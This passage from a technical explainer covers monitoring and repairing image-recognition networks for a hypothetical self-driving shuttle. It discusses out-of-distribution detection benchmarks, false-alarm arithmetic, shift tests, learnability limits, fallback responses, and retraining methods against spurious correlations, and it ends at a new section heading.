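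*AUROC* is the same measure as the AUC in the medical studies, and here it measures how well a score ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. The *false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection*, or FPR95, is the share of familiar inputs that the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. Some papers swap the roles of the two groups. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses FPR95 for the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95 percent of familiar ones.

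Yahiaoui and colleagues compared many scores on ImageNet-trained networks, using the standard OpenOOD benchmark. They count "unfamiliar" as positive, so their FPR95 should be a false-alarm rate. The "distant" pictures below, such as close-ups of textures, differ clearly from ImageNet's classes, while the "close" ones resemble them. ResNet-50 is an older type of network than ViT-B/16. ASH and SCALE adjust the activity in a late layer before computing a score. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, in percent.

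| Score | ResNet-50, distant | ResNet-50, close | ViT-B/16, distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 85.2 / 51.5 | 76.0 / 65.7 | 86.0 / 51.7 |
| Energy | 89.5 / 38.4 | 75.9 / 68.6 | 79.0 / 85.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 74.3 / 62.9 | 55.4 / 85.5 | 92.6 / 30.0 |
| ASH | 95.7 / 19.5 | 78.2 / 63.3 | 51.6 / 96.8 |
| SCALE | 96.5 / 16.5 | 81.4 / 59.8 | not given |
| Bounding boxes | 95.1 / 22.4 | 78.6 / 66.2 | 92.0 / 29.1 |

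Even SCALE, the best of these on ResNet-50, flags about 60 percent of familiar pictures when it is set to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones that are close to them. The ranking also depends heavily on the network. ASH is nearly the best on ResNet-50 but little better than guessing on ViT-B/16, whereas the Mahalanobis distance goes from worst to best. The order is different again for medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) uses another measure, with a maximum of 100, and on one of its benchmarks Mahalanobis scored 92.7 on close cases and SCALE only 64.1. A published ranking is therefore a poor guide for the shuttle's engineers, who would have to test the scores on their own detector.

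Stronger networks do better, at least on established tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports results for a large recent network, using the best of 21 detectors for each test set. FPR95 was between 12.2 and 18.8 percent on three carefully cleaned sets of unfamiliar pictures, but 65.0 percent on a new set of 655 pictures found in ImageNet's validation data. These figures are also optimistic because the best detector was chosen for each set after testing, while an engineer has to choose one before the unfamiliar input arrives.

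If all the unfamiliar pictures in such a test come from another collection, a detector may pass by responding to that collection's sharpness or style. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes an inflated gain in OOD detection to this kind of shortcut.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the shuttle has a monitor that catches 95 percent of unfamiliar frames and falsely flags 5 percent of familiar ones. This is much better than anything in the table. If one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then 100,000 frames contain 100 unfamiliar ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar frames. The probability that an alarm is true is therefore

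$$\frac{0.001\times 0.95}{0.001\times 0.95+0.999\times 0.05}\approx 0.019,$$

or about 2 percent. At ten frames a second, a false alarm comes every two seconds.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more unfamiliar frames. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar frames follow two bell curves of equal width, this monitor has an AUROC of 99 percent. For half its alarms to be true, the engineers would have to raise the threshold until the monitor flagged only one familiar frame in 2,000. It would then miss half the unfamiliar frames and still raise a false alarm about every three minutes.

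Combining frames can help much more. Suppose the monitor divides the video into blocks of five frames and raises an alarm only if it flags at least four of them. If the errors in successive frames were independent, the probability of a false alarm in a block would be

$$5\times 0.05^4\times 0.95+0.05^5\approx 0.00003,$$

which is one false alarm in about four and a half hours. The monitor would also catch 97.7 percent of unfamiliar objects that stayed in view for the whole block. The price is a delay of up to half a second, in which a shuttle at 30 km/h travels about four metres.

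Successive frames are not independent, though. If the five frames always agreed, the rule would produce a false alarm every ten seconds. The real interval is between ten seconds and four and a half hours, and the engineers can find it only by running the monitor on long stretches of ordinary driving. Combining frames averages out flicker in the score, but it doesn't prevent false alarms on familiar scenes that consistently score high, such as a street with a puddle that reflects a shop sign.

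### Has the whole stream shifted?

Judging whether one input is unfamiliar is a different task from testing whether a stream of inputs has shifted. A single mattress is unfamiliar, but it is weak evidence that the town has changed. A longer evening service can raise the error rate even if every frame is familiar.

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built a test for streams. They repeatedly show a small network one earlier image and one that has just arrived, in random order, and have it pick the newer one. If nothing has shifted, no network can do better than a coin toss. Luo and colleagues turn the results into a betting game that starts with a stake of 1. A correct answer multiplies the stake by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, so after $n$ pairs with $S_n$ correct answers it stands at

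$$M_n=\frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}.$$

The two multipliers average exactly 1, so the game is fair as long as there is no shift. A fair game that starts with 1 has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100 (Doob's inequality), so Luo and colleagues raise an alert at 100. This limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 percent over the entire run, however long, whereas the shuttle's monitor has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on every frame.

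Luo and colleagues tried this on simulated aircraft taxiing, a task other researchers have studied as TaxiNet. A network uses images from a camera on the aircraft to estimate its distance from the runway's centreline. The network had trained only on clear mornings, and in the dark it steered the aircraft off the runway. The researchers simulated 1,000 taxi runs at different times of day and took one random image from each. They used the morning and afternoon images as the earlier data, then presented the evening images in order. The table shows the results of 100 trials, with two versions of an older betting method for comparison.

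| Method | Average steps before the alert | Shifts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the newer image | 14.45 | 0 of 100 |
| Older method, on learned features | 37.44 | 1 of 100 |
| Older method, on raw images | 161.18 | 34 of 100 |

The stake needs at least 13 steps to reach 100, so the average of 14.45 is close to the minimum. The small network was nearly always right, even though the first evening images, from just after five o'clock, looked much like the afternoon ones. In 300 trials without a shift, the test raised two false alerts, a rate of 0.67 percent.

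Each step is a whole taxi run, so fourteen steps would take one aircraft many flights but a busy fleet perhaps an hour. Luo and colleagues used one image per run because images from the same run are so alike that several unusual images may be no better evidence than one. The test suits slow changes, such as a camera working loose or paint wearing off, and they do not intend it to stop an aircraft in the middle of a run. In a trial with a real robot that docked by camera, they covered a little more of the docking target after each attempt. The test raised an alert at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30.

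The test responds to any visible change, including harmless ones. It would raise an alert when the trees along the shuttle's route lost their leaves, even if the detector worked just as well in winter.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Critics dispute all three premises behind the argument for out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors: that a network errs mainly on unfamiliar inputs, that a score computed from the network can identify those inputs, and that engineers can build the detector without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will occur.

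Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a network isn't necessarily wrong when its input is unfamiliar. One of their networks labelled 93.7 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly, and 80.4 percent after they brightened the pictures noticeably. A monitor that rejected every brightened picture would have thrown away mostly correct answers.

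Networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that a network failed to learn even though it was in the training data. To measure how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues considered a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, which rejects every image from outside the training distribution and accepts all others. Even when the outside images belonged to entirely new classes, the perfect monitor missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most experiments. It missed more when the images were only blurred, brightened or pixelated.

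On the road, the share of errors made on familiar inputs could be far higher than in such experiments, because unfamiliar inputs are rarer there. If one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the shuttle's detector errs on 2 percent of the rest, it makes about 20 errors on familiar frames for every one on an unfamiliar frame, so a perfect OOD monitor would catch about 5 percent of all errors. Those may well be the most dangerous, since an unknown object can stay unrecognised until the shuttle hits it.

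Guérin and colleagues would keep the detectors but judge their scores by how many wrong outputs they catch, which needs no new methods. This approach also suggests a small improvement. When they left out training pictures that the network had misclassified, a monitor based on bounding boxes caught 77 percent of errors, up from 75, with almost no increase in false alarms. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, developed a single measure meant to catch both errors on familiar pictures and unfamiliar inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) has since adopted the distinction for aircraft that land by camera, with separate monitors for the stated operating conditions, the training distribution and the network's own reliability.

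This reply is sound but limited, because counting caught errors requires labelled examples of them. No such examples exist for a hazard that nobody has filmed, so engineers still have to assume that a monitor that catches known errors will also catch unknown ones.

### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that the scores do not measure unfamiliarity. A network trained to tell cars from trucks learns features that separate the two. Its training does not require it to learn what separates both from dogs, so the features it computes for a dog may match those of an ordinary truck.

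Detectors that rely on a network's features can miss an unfamiliar input if its features resemble those of a familiar class. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was 95 percent accurate, but its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Scores based on confidence have a different weakness, because a network can be unsure about a familiar picture. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, any of which could be the right answer. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

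Several obvious remedies have drawbacks:

- Engineers can train the network to be unsure about a collection of outliers. In one experiment this improved detection on most test sets but lowered accuracy on distorted familiar pictures by more than 10 percent.
- They can add a label for "anything else". A network whose examples for that label were cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as outsiders, but not hamsters, which were too close to its familiar class of porcupines.
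- They can use a bigger network with broader pretraining. This helps, as Li and colleagues accept. But with the largest network they tried, even a classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures could not separate them fully, so no score based on those features could either.

A score may still be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly the right thing. Most AUROC figures in the table are far above 50 percent, and the strong network in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* did well on three of the four sets mentioned. Li and colleagues have shown that the scores must fail on some inputs, but their experiments cannot show how often this would happen on the road, because that depends on what appears there.

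Failures caused by shortcuts are harder for a monitor to detect. Suppose the shuttle's detector relies on zebra crossings to recognize pedestrians, and someone steps out between parked cars. The asphalt and cars look ordinary, and the training data contain thousands of similar streets labeled "no pedestrian". The detector gives that label with high confidence and the features are close to their usual average, so the monitor raises no alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold would not help, because the image's score is typical of familiar images.

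*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) addresses a similar failure, in which an input looks valid and the output is confident but the features the task needs are missing. It proposes checking inside the network for those features and discarding the output if they are absent. This makes sense for a landing aircraft, which should always have a runway in view, but is less useful for a pedestrian detector, because pedestrian features are normally absent when the street is empty. Engineers would do better to find the shortcut before release, by editing images, than to rely on an OOD monitor to catch its effects.

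### Detection is impossible without assumptions

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined whether any procedure can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable if some procedure approaches the best possible detector as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every distribution considered.

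If the distributions can be anything at all, there is provably no training procedure that always produces a reliable detector of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the training data contain no misty pictures. Mist may be a harmless part of ordinary use that happened to be missing from the sample, or it may come from something the network cannot handle. The training data are the same either way, so any detector trained on them treats mist the same way in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

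Fang and colleagues show that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection is learnable for ordinary fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values. But a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels can take more than $10^{24{,}000}$ forms, so a guarantee that relies on this number being finite has no practical use.

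Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, but they conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that detection works reasonably well in practice. They relax the definition of learnability so that the amount of data required can depend on the distribution, and several of the negative results then become positive. In the example, if the engineers keep collecting data, they will eventually record the mist that occurs in ordinary use.

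That guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because the engineers cannot tell whether they have collected enough data. For a safety argument, they have to state what kinds of unfamiliar input they expect and test the monitor on those, which leaves it untested on hazards that nobody has imagined.

### What should follow an alarm

When a network that reads X-rays abstains, a doctor can read the image instead. But if the shuttle's detector abstains at 30 km/h, the shuttle still has to steer and brake, and a sudden stop can throw passengers to the floor or leave the vehicle on a railway crossing. A remote employee can help a vehicle that has already stopped, as happened after the Zoox taxi drove into smoke, but can't respond in time when a moving vehicle has to react within a second.

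Because so few alarms are true, the response to a single alarm can't be too drastic. With 4,995 false alarms for every 95 true ones, a response does more good than harm only if it prevents more than about 53 times as much harm in a true case as it causes in a false one. Slowing from 30 to 25 km/h could meet that condition, but emergency braking probably would not. The engineers could therefore have the shuttle slow slightly after one flagged frame and brake harder only if the alarm persists or the radar also detects an obstacle.

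The right response also depends on what is unfamiliar. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that filtering out noise or switching to a backup sensor can help with a faulty camera or bad weather. If an object belongs to no class the network knows, the network will misclassify it even in a clear image, so the fallback must not depend on the network classifying it correctly.

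One such fallback uses no neural networks. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), an alarm switches a car's perception to a conventional program, so the car can keep driving in a controlled way instead of only braking. But simple sensing is coarse. Ferreira and colleagues explain that a laser can measure the distance to an object but cannot tell whether it is a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, or a moving vehicle, for which it need only slow slightly. If the car treats every object as a pedestrian, it will stop constantly.

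In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) propose a two-part replacement for the practice of detecting a shift and abstaining. They object that this practice flags many shifts the system could have handled, and that needless alarms wear down the people who have to respond to them, as has happened with medical monitors.

The first part monitors safety directly by predicting how the vehicle and nearby obstacles will move and computing by how much the vehicle will satisfy a safety rule. It allows for a margin of error, which it adjusts as its predictions turn out better or worse. Suppose the rule is to stay two metres from any obstacle and the smallest predicted gap is 3.1 metres. With a margin of 0.8 metres, the gap should be at least 2.3 metres, so there is no alarm. If unfamiliar conditions make the predictions worse and the margin grows to 1.5 metres, the gap could be as small as 1.6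 metres and the alarm goes off. Lin and Lee report that in simulated driving the monitor caught most violations in good time, even under distribution shift.

The second part tries to make the input usable again without changing the network. A program applies a series of corrections to the images, such as removing noise or evening out the brightness, to bring them closer to the training data. The corrections restored part of the accuracy that image classifiers had lost to bad weather and distortion.

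Measuring the distance to a collision is closer to what the town cares about than measuring how unusual a picture is, and it should produce fewer pointless alarms. But the program needs the obstacles' positions, and if it gets them from the same detector that missed the pedestrian, it will predict a clear road. Evening out the brightness also cannot make a network recognise an electric scooter if it has no label for one.

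*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the world, warns that a fault in shared sensors, models or timing can defeat several safeguards at once, and calls for testing the safeguards together as well as separately. On the shuttle, low sun shining into the camera could hide a person from both the detector and the safety monitor. A radar that can trigger the brakes without input from either would still work.

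## Retraining to repair a failure

Engineers who know why a network fails usually repair it by retraining it. They can change the training examples, adjust how much each one counts, or retrain only part of the network. The right choice depends on the cause of the failure. For example, adding examples can fill a gap in the training data, but it won't necessarily stop the network from relying on a spurious correlation.

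### Filling gaps and adapting to shifts

Engineers repair a coverage gap by filming or synthesising examples of the missing case and adding them to the training set, so they must know which case is missing and what the correct output is. If the shuttle's engineers add 500 pictures of wheelchair users at dusk, these make up only 0.25 percent of the set and barely affect the average loss. Counting each new picture ten times raises their share to 2.4 percent but adds no variety.

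If the scenes are familiar and only their proportions have changed, engineers who know the new proportions can apply the importance weights described earlier to the training loss. If the new scenes are absent from the old data, engineers have to retrain the network on examples from the new conditions.

Retraining only the last layer takes little computation, but it can use only the features the network has already learned. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on a mixture of ordinary photographs and versions whose texture they had replaced. Accuracy on distorted photographs rose from 39.8 to 40.7 percent, while a network trained on the same mixture from the start reached 45.7 percent.

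### Balanced groups and group DRO

To repair a shortcut, engineers have to stop the misleading cue from helping the network predict the training labels. The simplest way is to keep every picture in the smallest group and randomly discard pictures from the others until all the groups are the same size. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training pictures.

Group DRO keeps all the pictures but changes what training minimises:

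$$\min_w\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Suppose a common group makes up 95 percent of the data and has a loss of 0.1, while a rare group has a loss of 1.5. Suppose also that a change to the network would raise the common group's loss to 0.2 and lower the rare group's to 0.6. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it would not make this change, which raises the average from 0.17 to 0.22. Group DRO would make it, because it minimizes the highest group loss, which falls from 1.5 to 0.6.

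Accuracy on small groups also tends to be lower for new pictures than for training pictures. In one Waterbirds network trained with group DRO, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in the group and $C$ is a constant that engineers choose. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest.

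Both methods require someone to identify the cue and label it in every training picture. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) avoids most of this labelling. It trains a network briefly, then trains again with extra weight on the training examples the first network got wrong. It still uses group labels on the validation set to choose its settings.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a spurious cue has often learned the core feature too, so Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only the last layer. They train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with one trained on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. They train this new layer ten times, each on a different random selection of data, and average the weights. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

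The table gives the worst-group accuracy, in percent, that Kirichenko and colleagues report. The tasks are Waterbirds, recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another.

| Method | Data that need group labels | Waterbirds | Blond hair | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 |
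| Groups of equal size | Training and validation | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| New last layer | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |

Retraining the last layer does about as well as group DRO, needs far fewer labels, and takes minutes on a single graphics processor. Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent on Waterbirds and from 95.3 to 91.3 percent on hair colour, which matters if the correlation still holds for most cases in use. The new layer also needs pictures that the network has not trained on. Reusing training pictures worked worse, probably because the network had already memorised the exceptions among them.

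Retraining only the last layer fails if the network never learned the core feature. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted cues, such as a coloured border. Retraining the last layer on pictures with the cues scrambled gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0 percent, while retraining the whole network gave 71.3 percent. With a pretrained network and bird photographs, retraining the last layer alone gave 95.7 percent, close to the 98.2 percent from full retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

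### Erasing the influence of harmful examples

Some failures come from bad training examples, such as pictures with wrong labels. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (Tanno, Pradier and colleagues, 2022) introduces a way to find these examples and undo their effect without training a new network.

They begin by fine-tuning a copy of the network on some of its known failures, with the correct labels and a penalty on changing important weights. They then check which of the original training examples the copy fits less well than before. For a training example $z$, the score is

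$$r(z)=\ln p(z\mid w)-\ln p(z\mid w_F),$$

where $p(z\mid w)$ is the probability that the original network gives to the example's training label, and $w_F$ are the weights of the copy. Suppose someone labelled a handwritten 7 as a 1. If the probability of "1" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 once the copy has learned from other misread 7s, the score is $\ln 3\approx 1.1$. A positive score means that the example conflicts with the correction. Tanno and colleagues then discard the copy and adjust the original network to make the highest-scoring examples less probable, again with a penalty that holds the other behaviour in place.

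In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs with some labels swapped, the method found the wrong labels faster than older methods did. Another test added random noise to 30 percent of the pictures in some classes. The method mostly picked out pictures without added noise, many of them ambiguous. This was the better choice, since removing all the noisy pictures barely reduced the failures.

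The approach assumes that harmful training examples caused the failure. It cannot fill a gap in the training data, because there are no harmful examples to erase. It also seems poorly suited to the zebra-crossing shortcut, which the network learned from thousands of correctly labelled pictures.

### Repairs with a proof

Retraining doesn't guarantee that the network will get even the added examples right. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) calculate a change to one layer that guarantees this.

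Repairing a ReLU network is difficult because a weight affects both which units are on and what the network outputs once they are on. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects with two copies of the network. The first keeps its old weights and determines which units are on. The second uses that on-off pattern to compute the output. If they change one layer of the second copy, the output for any fixed input changes in proportion to the change in the weights.

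In their small example, the network outputs −0.5 for an input of 0.5, and the output should be between −1 and −0.8. For an input of 1.5 it outputs −1, and this should be between −0.2 and 0. With weight changes $\Delta_2$, $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$, the new outputs are

$$N'(0.5)=-0.5-0.5\Delta_2,\qquad N'(1.5)=-1-1.5\Delta_2+1.5\Delta_3+\Delta_4.$$

Linear programming, a standard technique for such problems, finds the smallest changes that meet both requirements. These changes are $\Delta_2=0.6$, $\Delta_3\approx 1.13$ and $\Delta_4=0$, and they give outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

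The method proves that the repair corrects every input the engineers listed and that no smaller change to that layer would. If no change to the layer can correct them all, the method proves that instead. For ReLU networks, the list can also include whole regions, such as every mixture of a clear picture and a foggy version of it. Such a region divides into pieces within which the network is linear, so checking the corners of each piece is enough. The guarantee does not extend to inputs off the list, and the smallest change in the weights may not be the smallest change in behaviour.

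The effect of a repair on inputs outside the list therefore has to be measured. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a digit classifier on 100 digits, each at every level of fog from none to full. Accuracy on other foggy digits rose from 19.5 to 65.5 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate reached 79.5 percent and lost less accuracy on clear digits, but with another learning rate it reached only 57.2 percent and lost far more accuracy on clear digits. On these digits, the proof ensured reliability on the listed inputs, but the repair did not generalise better than well-tuned fine-tuning.

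They also repaired a network that tells aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its input has five dimensions, but their method for finding the network's linear pieces could handle only two, so they repaired it on ten two-dimensional slices of the input space. Outside those slices, 290 of 5,466 violations of a safety rule remained after the repair. The repair caused no new errors on 5,466 inputs that the network had handled correctly before.

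### Has the network learned the concept or memorised the pictures?

A large network can correct its errors on the added pictures by memorising them, without learning anything that helps with similar cases. Group DRO shows how completely this can happen. Sagawa and colleagues measured these worst-group accuracies on the hair-colour task, in percent:

| Training with group DRO | Training pictures | Test pictures |
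|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits everything | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| With a strong penalty on large weights | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Stopped early | 85.1 | 88.3 |

The network trained with group DRO that classified every training picture correctly scored 41.1 percent on the worst test group, the same as an ordinary network. Group DRO works by reducing the highest group loss, so it has nothing left to correct once every group's training loss is close to zero. Preventing a perfect fit to the training pictures more than doubled accuracy on the worst test group.

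*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) isolates the mechanism in a simple artificial task. A network first relies on the spurious cue, which works for most examples. If the exceptions have no distinguishing details, the network can fit them only by shifting towards the core feature, and it then generalises well. If each example has its own details, the network uses them to memorise the exceptions and keeps relying on the cue. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this kind of memorisation to a small portion of a network's neurons.

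Engineers can test whether a network has merely memorised its corrections by setting aside some of the known failures before retraining. Tanno and colleagues did this with half of the misclassified test pictures in one experiment, and Sotoudeh and Thakur kept separate foggy digits to measure generalisation. Suppose the shuttle's detector has missed 400 wheelchair users, each in a separate encounter. The engineers add pictures of 200 of them to the training set and hold back pictures of the other 200. If the retrained detector finds 198 of the people in the added pictures but only 50 of those in the held-back pictures, it has mostly memorised the added pictures. If it finds 160 of those in the held-back pictures, it has learned something more general.

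Even the 50 may not be due to the repair. The engineers selected these pictures because the old detector failed on them, so a new detector with a different random seed would get some of them right by luck. They should also retrain a detector without the added pictures. If it finds 45 of the 200, the repair accounts for only about five of the 50.

A retrained network can pass this test and still rely on a shortcut. If all 400 people were on zebra crossings, a detector that relied on the stripes would do well on both halves. Erasing the stripes from the held-out pictures would reveal the shortcut.

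### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

Real pictures contain many cues, unlike those in Waterbirds, which have one planted cue. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset to test how suppressing one cue affects a model's reliance on the others. The task is to classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Li and colleagues pasted each car onto an urban or country background and placed an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

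In the training data, the background and the object each match the car 95 percent of the time, independently of each other. Both cues match in 90.25 percent of pictures, only one matches in 9.5 percent, and neither matches in 0.25 percent. In the test data, all combinations are equally common. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a network loses when one or both cues do not match the car, compared with its accuracy on the training mixture.

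| Method | Cue labels used | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| New last layer | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| New last layer | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

Li and colleagues also used cue labels to decide when to stop training, but the results for ordinary networks stopped in different ways stayed within a point of the top row. Group DRO with background labels cut the loss from misleading backgrounds by more than two thirds but more than doubled the loss from misleading objects. In all eight runs in which a method had labels for only one cue, the loss from the other cue grew by 21 to 290 percent.

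Methods that infer the cue had the same problem. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6 percent of pictures and the object in 60.6 percent. After two passes, both figures were a little over 70 percent. JTT uses the errors of such a briefly trained network, so its effect depended on when that network's training stopped. After one pass, JTT reduced the loss from backgrounds to 8.1 points and raised the loss from objects to 13.3. After two, the loss was 23.3 points from backgrounds and 5.3 from objects.

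Li and colleagues found a natural example in ImageNet, where many pictures of cardboard cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to all the test pictures lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. This drop is strong evidence of a shortcut, but the evidence that repairs strengthen the shortcut is weaker. Training against reliance on texture increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 percentage points, a difference of three pictures in a test set with 50 pictures of cartons.

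Their own remedy, *Last Layer Ensemble*, trains one last layer for each type of cue, on pictures with that cue altered. Another small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture resembles, and its estimate sets each layer's weight. On UrbanCars the losses fell to 2.1 points for backgrounds, 2.7 for objects and 5.9 for both. The method needs no labels for individual pictures, but engineers must know every type of cue and have a way to alter it.

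### Does reliance really move to the other cue?

A larger loss from misleading objects suggests that the network now relies more on objects. Alavi shows that it can also arise when reliance on objects stays the same. In a simplified linear model, the network's margin on a picture is

$$M=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\text{cues that agree}}s_j-\sum_{\text{cues that mislead}}s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the strength of cue $j$, and the answer is right if $M$ is positive. Training on pictures with a scrambled cue removes that cue from the sum. Suppose the core feature has a strength of 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5.

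| Pictures | Margin before | Background removed | Both cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Only the background misleads | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Only the object misleads | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both cues mislead | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Removing the background makes the network fail when only the object misleads, even though the object's strength is still 1.5. In those cases, the background had happened to favor the correct answer and outweighed the object. The lowest margin still rises, from −2.5 to −0.5, and Alavi proves that removing more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model.

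The UrbanCars results fit this account fairly well. In all eight runs with labels for one cue, accuracy rose on pictures where both cues mislead. With group DRO and background labels, for example, it rose from 29.3 to 39.5 percent. But the guarantee does not cover every training method. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another, reduced the drop in accuracy caused by misleading objects but lowered accuracy when both cues mislead from 28.4 to 10.1 percent. To find out whether a repair has increased reliance on the object, engineers would have to swap the object in the same pictures and compare how much the score changes before and after the repair.

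Alavi's experiments showed the same pattern with bird photographs that had two misleading cues, the background and a watermark. Removing the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 percent. Removing both cues raised it to 98.2 percent. For a shuttle, the 3.8-point loss still matters if pictures with one misleading cue are far more common than pictures with two.

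Alavi's repair method, PEEL, edits one suspected cue at a time and measures how much the network's score changes. It then retrains the network on pictures with the influential cues scrambled. Exact edits were possible on UrbanCars because Li and colleagues had assembled its pictures from separate parts. With these edits, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0 to 94.1 percent, compared with 80.5 percent for group DRO. With edits from an image generator, worst-group accuracy was 72.0 percent, and on hair colour the method did slightly worse than ordinary training. Across the datasets tested, only 14 to 43 percent of the accepted generated edits changed the background.

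Edits that change the wrong thing harm retraining more than edits that change nothing. In the bird experiment, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4 to 63.4 percent when 5 percent of the edits swapped the bird but kept the original label, while the watermark was still a usable cue. Checking a sample of edits by hand before retraining would reveal an error rate like that.

### Repairing large pretrained models

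Broad pretraining does not prevent these trade-offs. Li and colleagues tested a model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, with only a new last layer trained on ImageNet. It handled drawings and other renditions much better than a comparable network trained on ImageNet alone, but it lost 10.4 points when the background changed, while the other network lost 5.4.

More recent studies have found similar interactions between cues. *MiMu* (2025) examines shortcuts in transformers, the type of network behind most large models. It reports that a model relied less on the background when its training pictures also had watermarks. Alavi repeated the bird experiment with a vision transformer from CLIP. Average accuracy in each group moved in the direction the theory predicts, whether Alavi trained the whole model or only a new last layer.

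Large models can still learn repairs that generalise. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, fine-tuning helped even with types of cue that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Testing on new types of cue is stricter than testing on new pictures of the same cue, because memorising the training pictures, or even their cues, would not help.

Engineers who can easily make many kinds of rewrite that leave the correct answer unchanged may also do better to train on all of them than to diagnose which one the model needs. Alavi tried 12 such kinds on a task that compares the meanings of sentences. Training on all 12 raised accuracy on deliberately misleading sentences from 59.0 to 64.7 percent, while versions that chose rewrites based on the model's behaviour reached at most 62.8 percent.

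## How retraining unlearns correct behaviour

The same weights contribute to many of a network's outputs, so a change that corrects one output can make another wrong. When the shuttle's engineers retrain the detector to find wheelchair users at dusk, they also change weights that it uses to find children at noon.

### A step that lowers one loss and raises another

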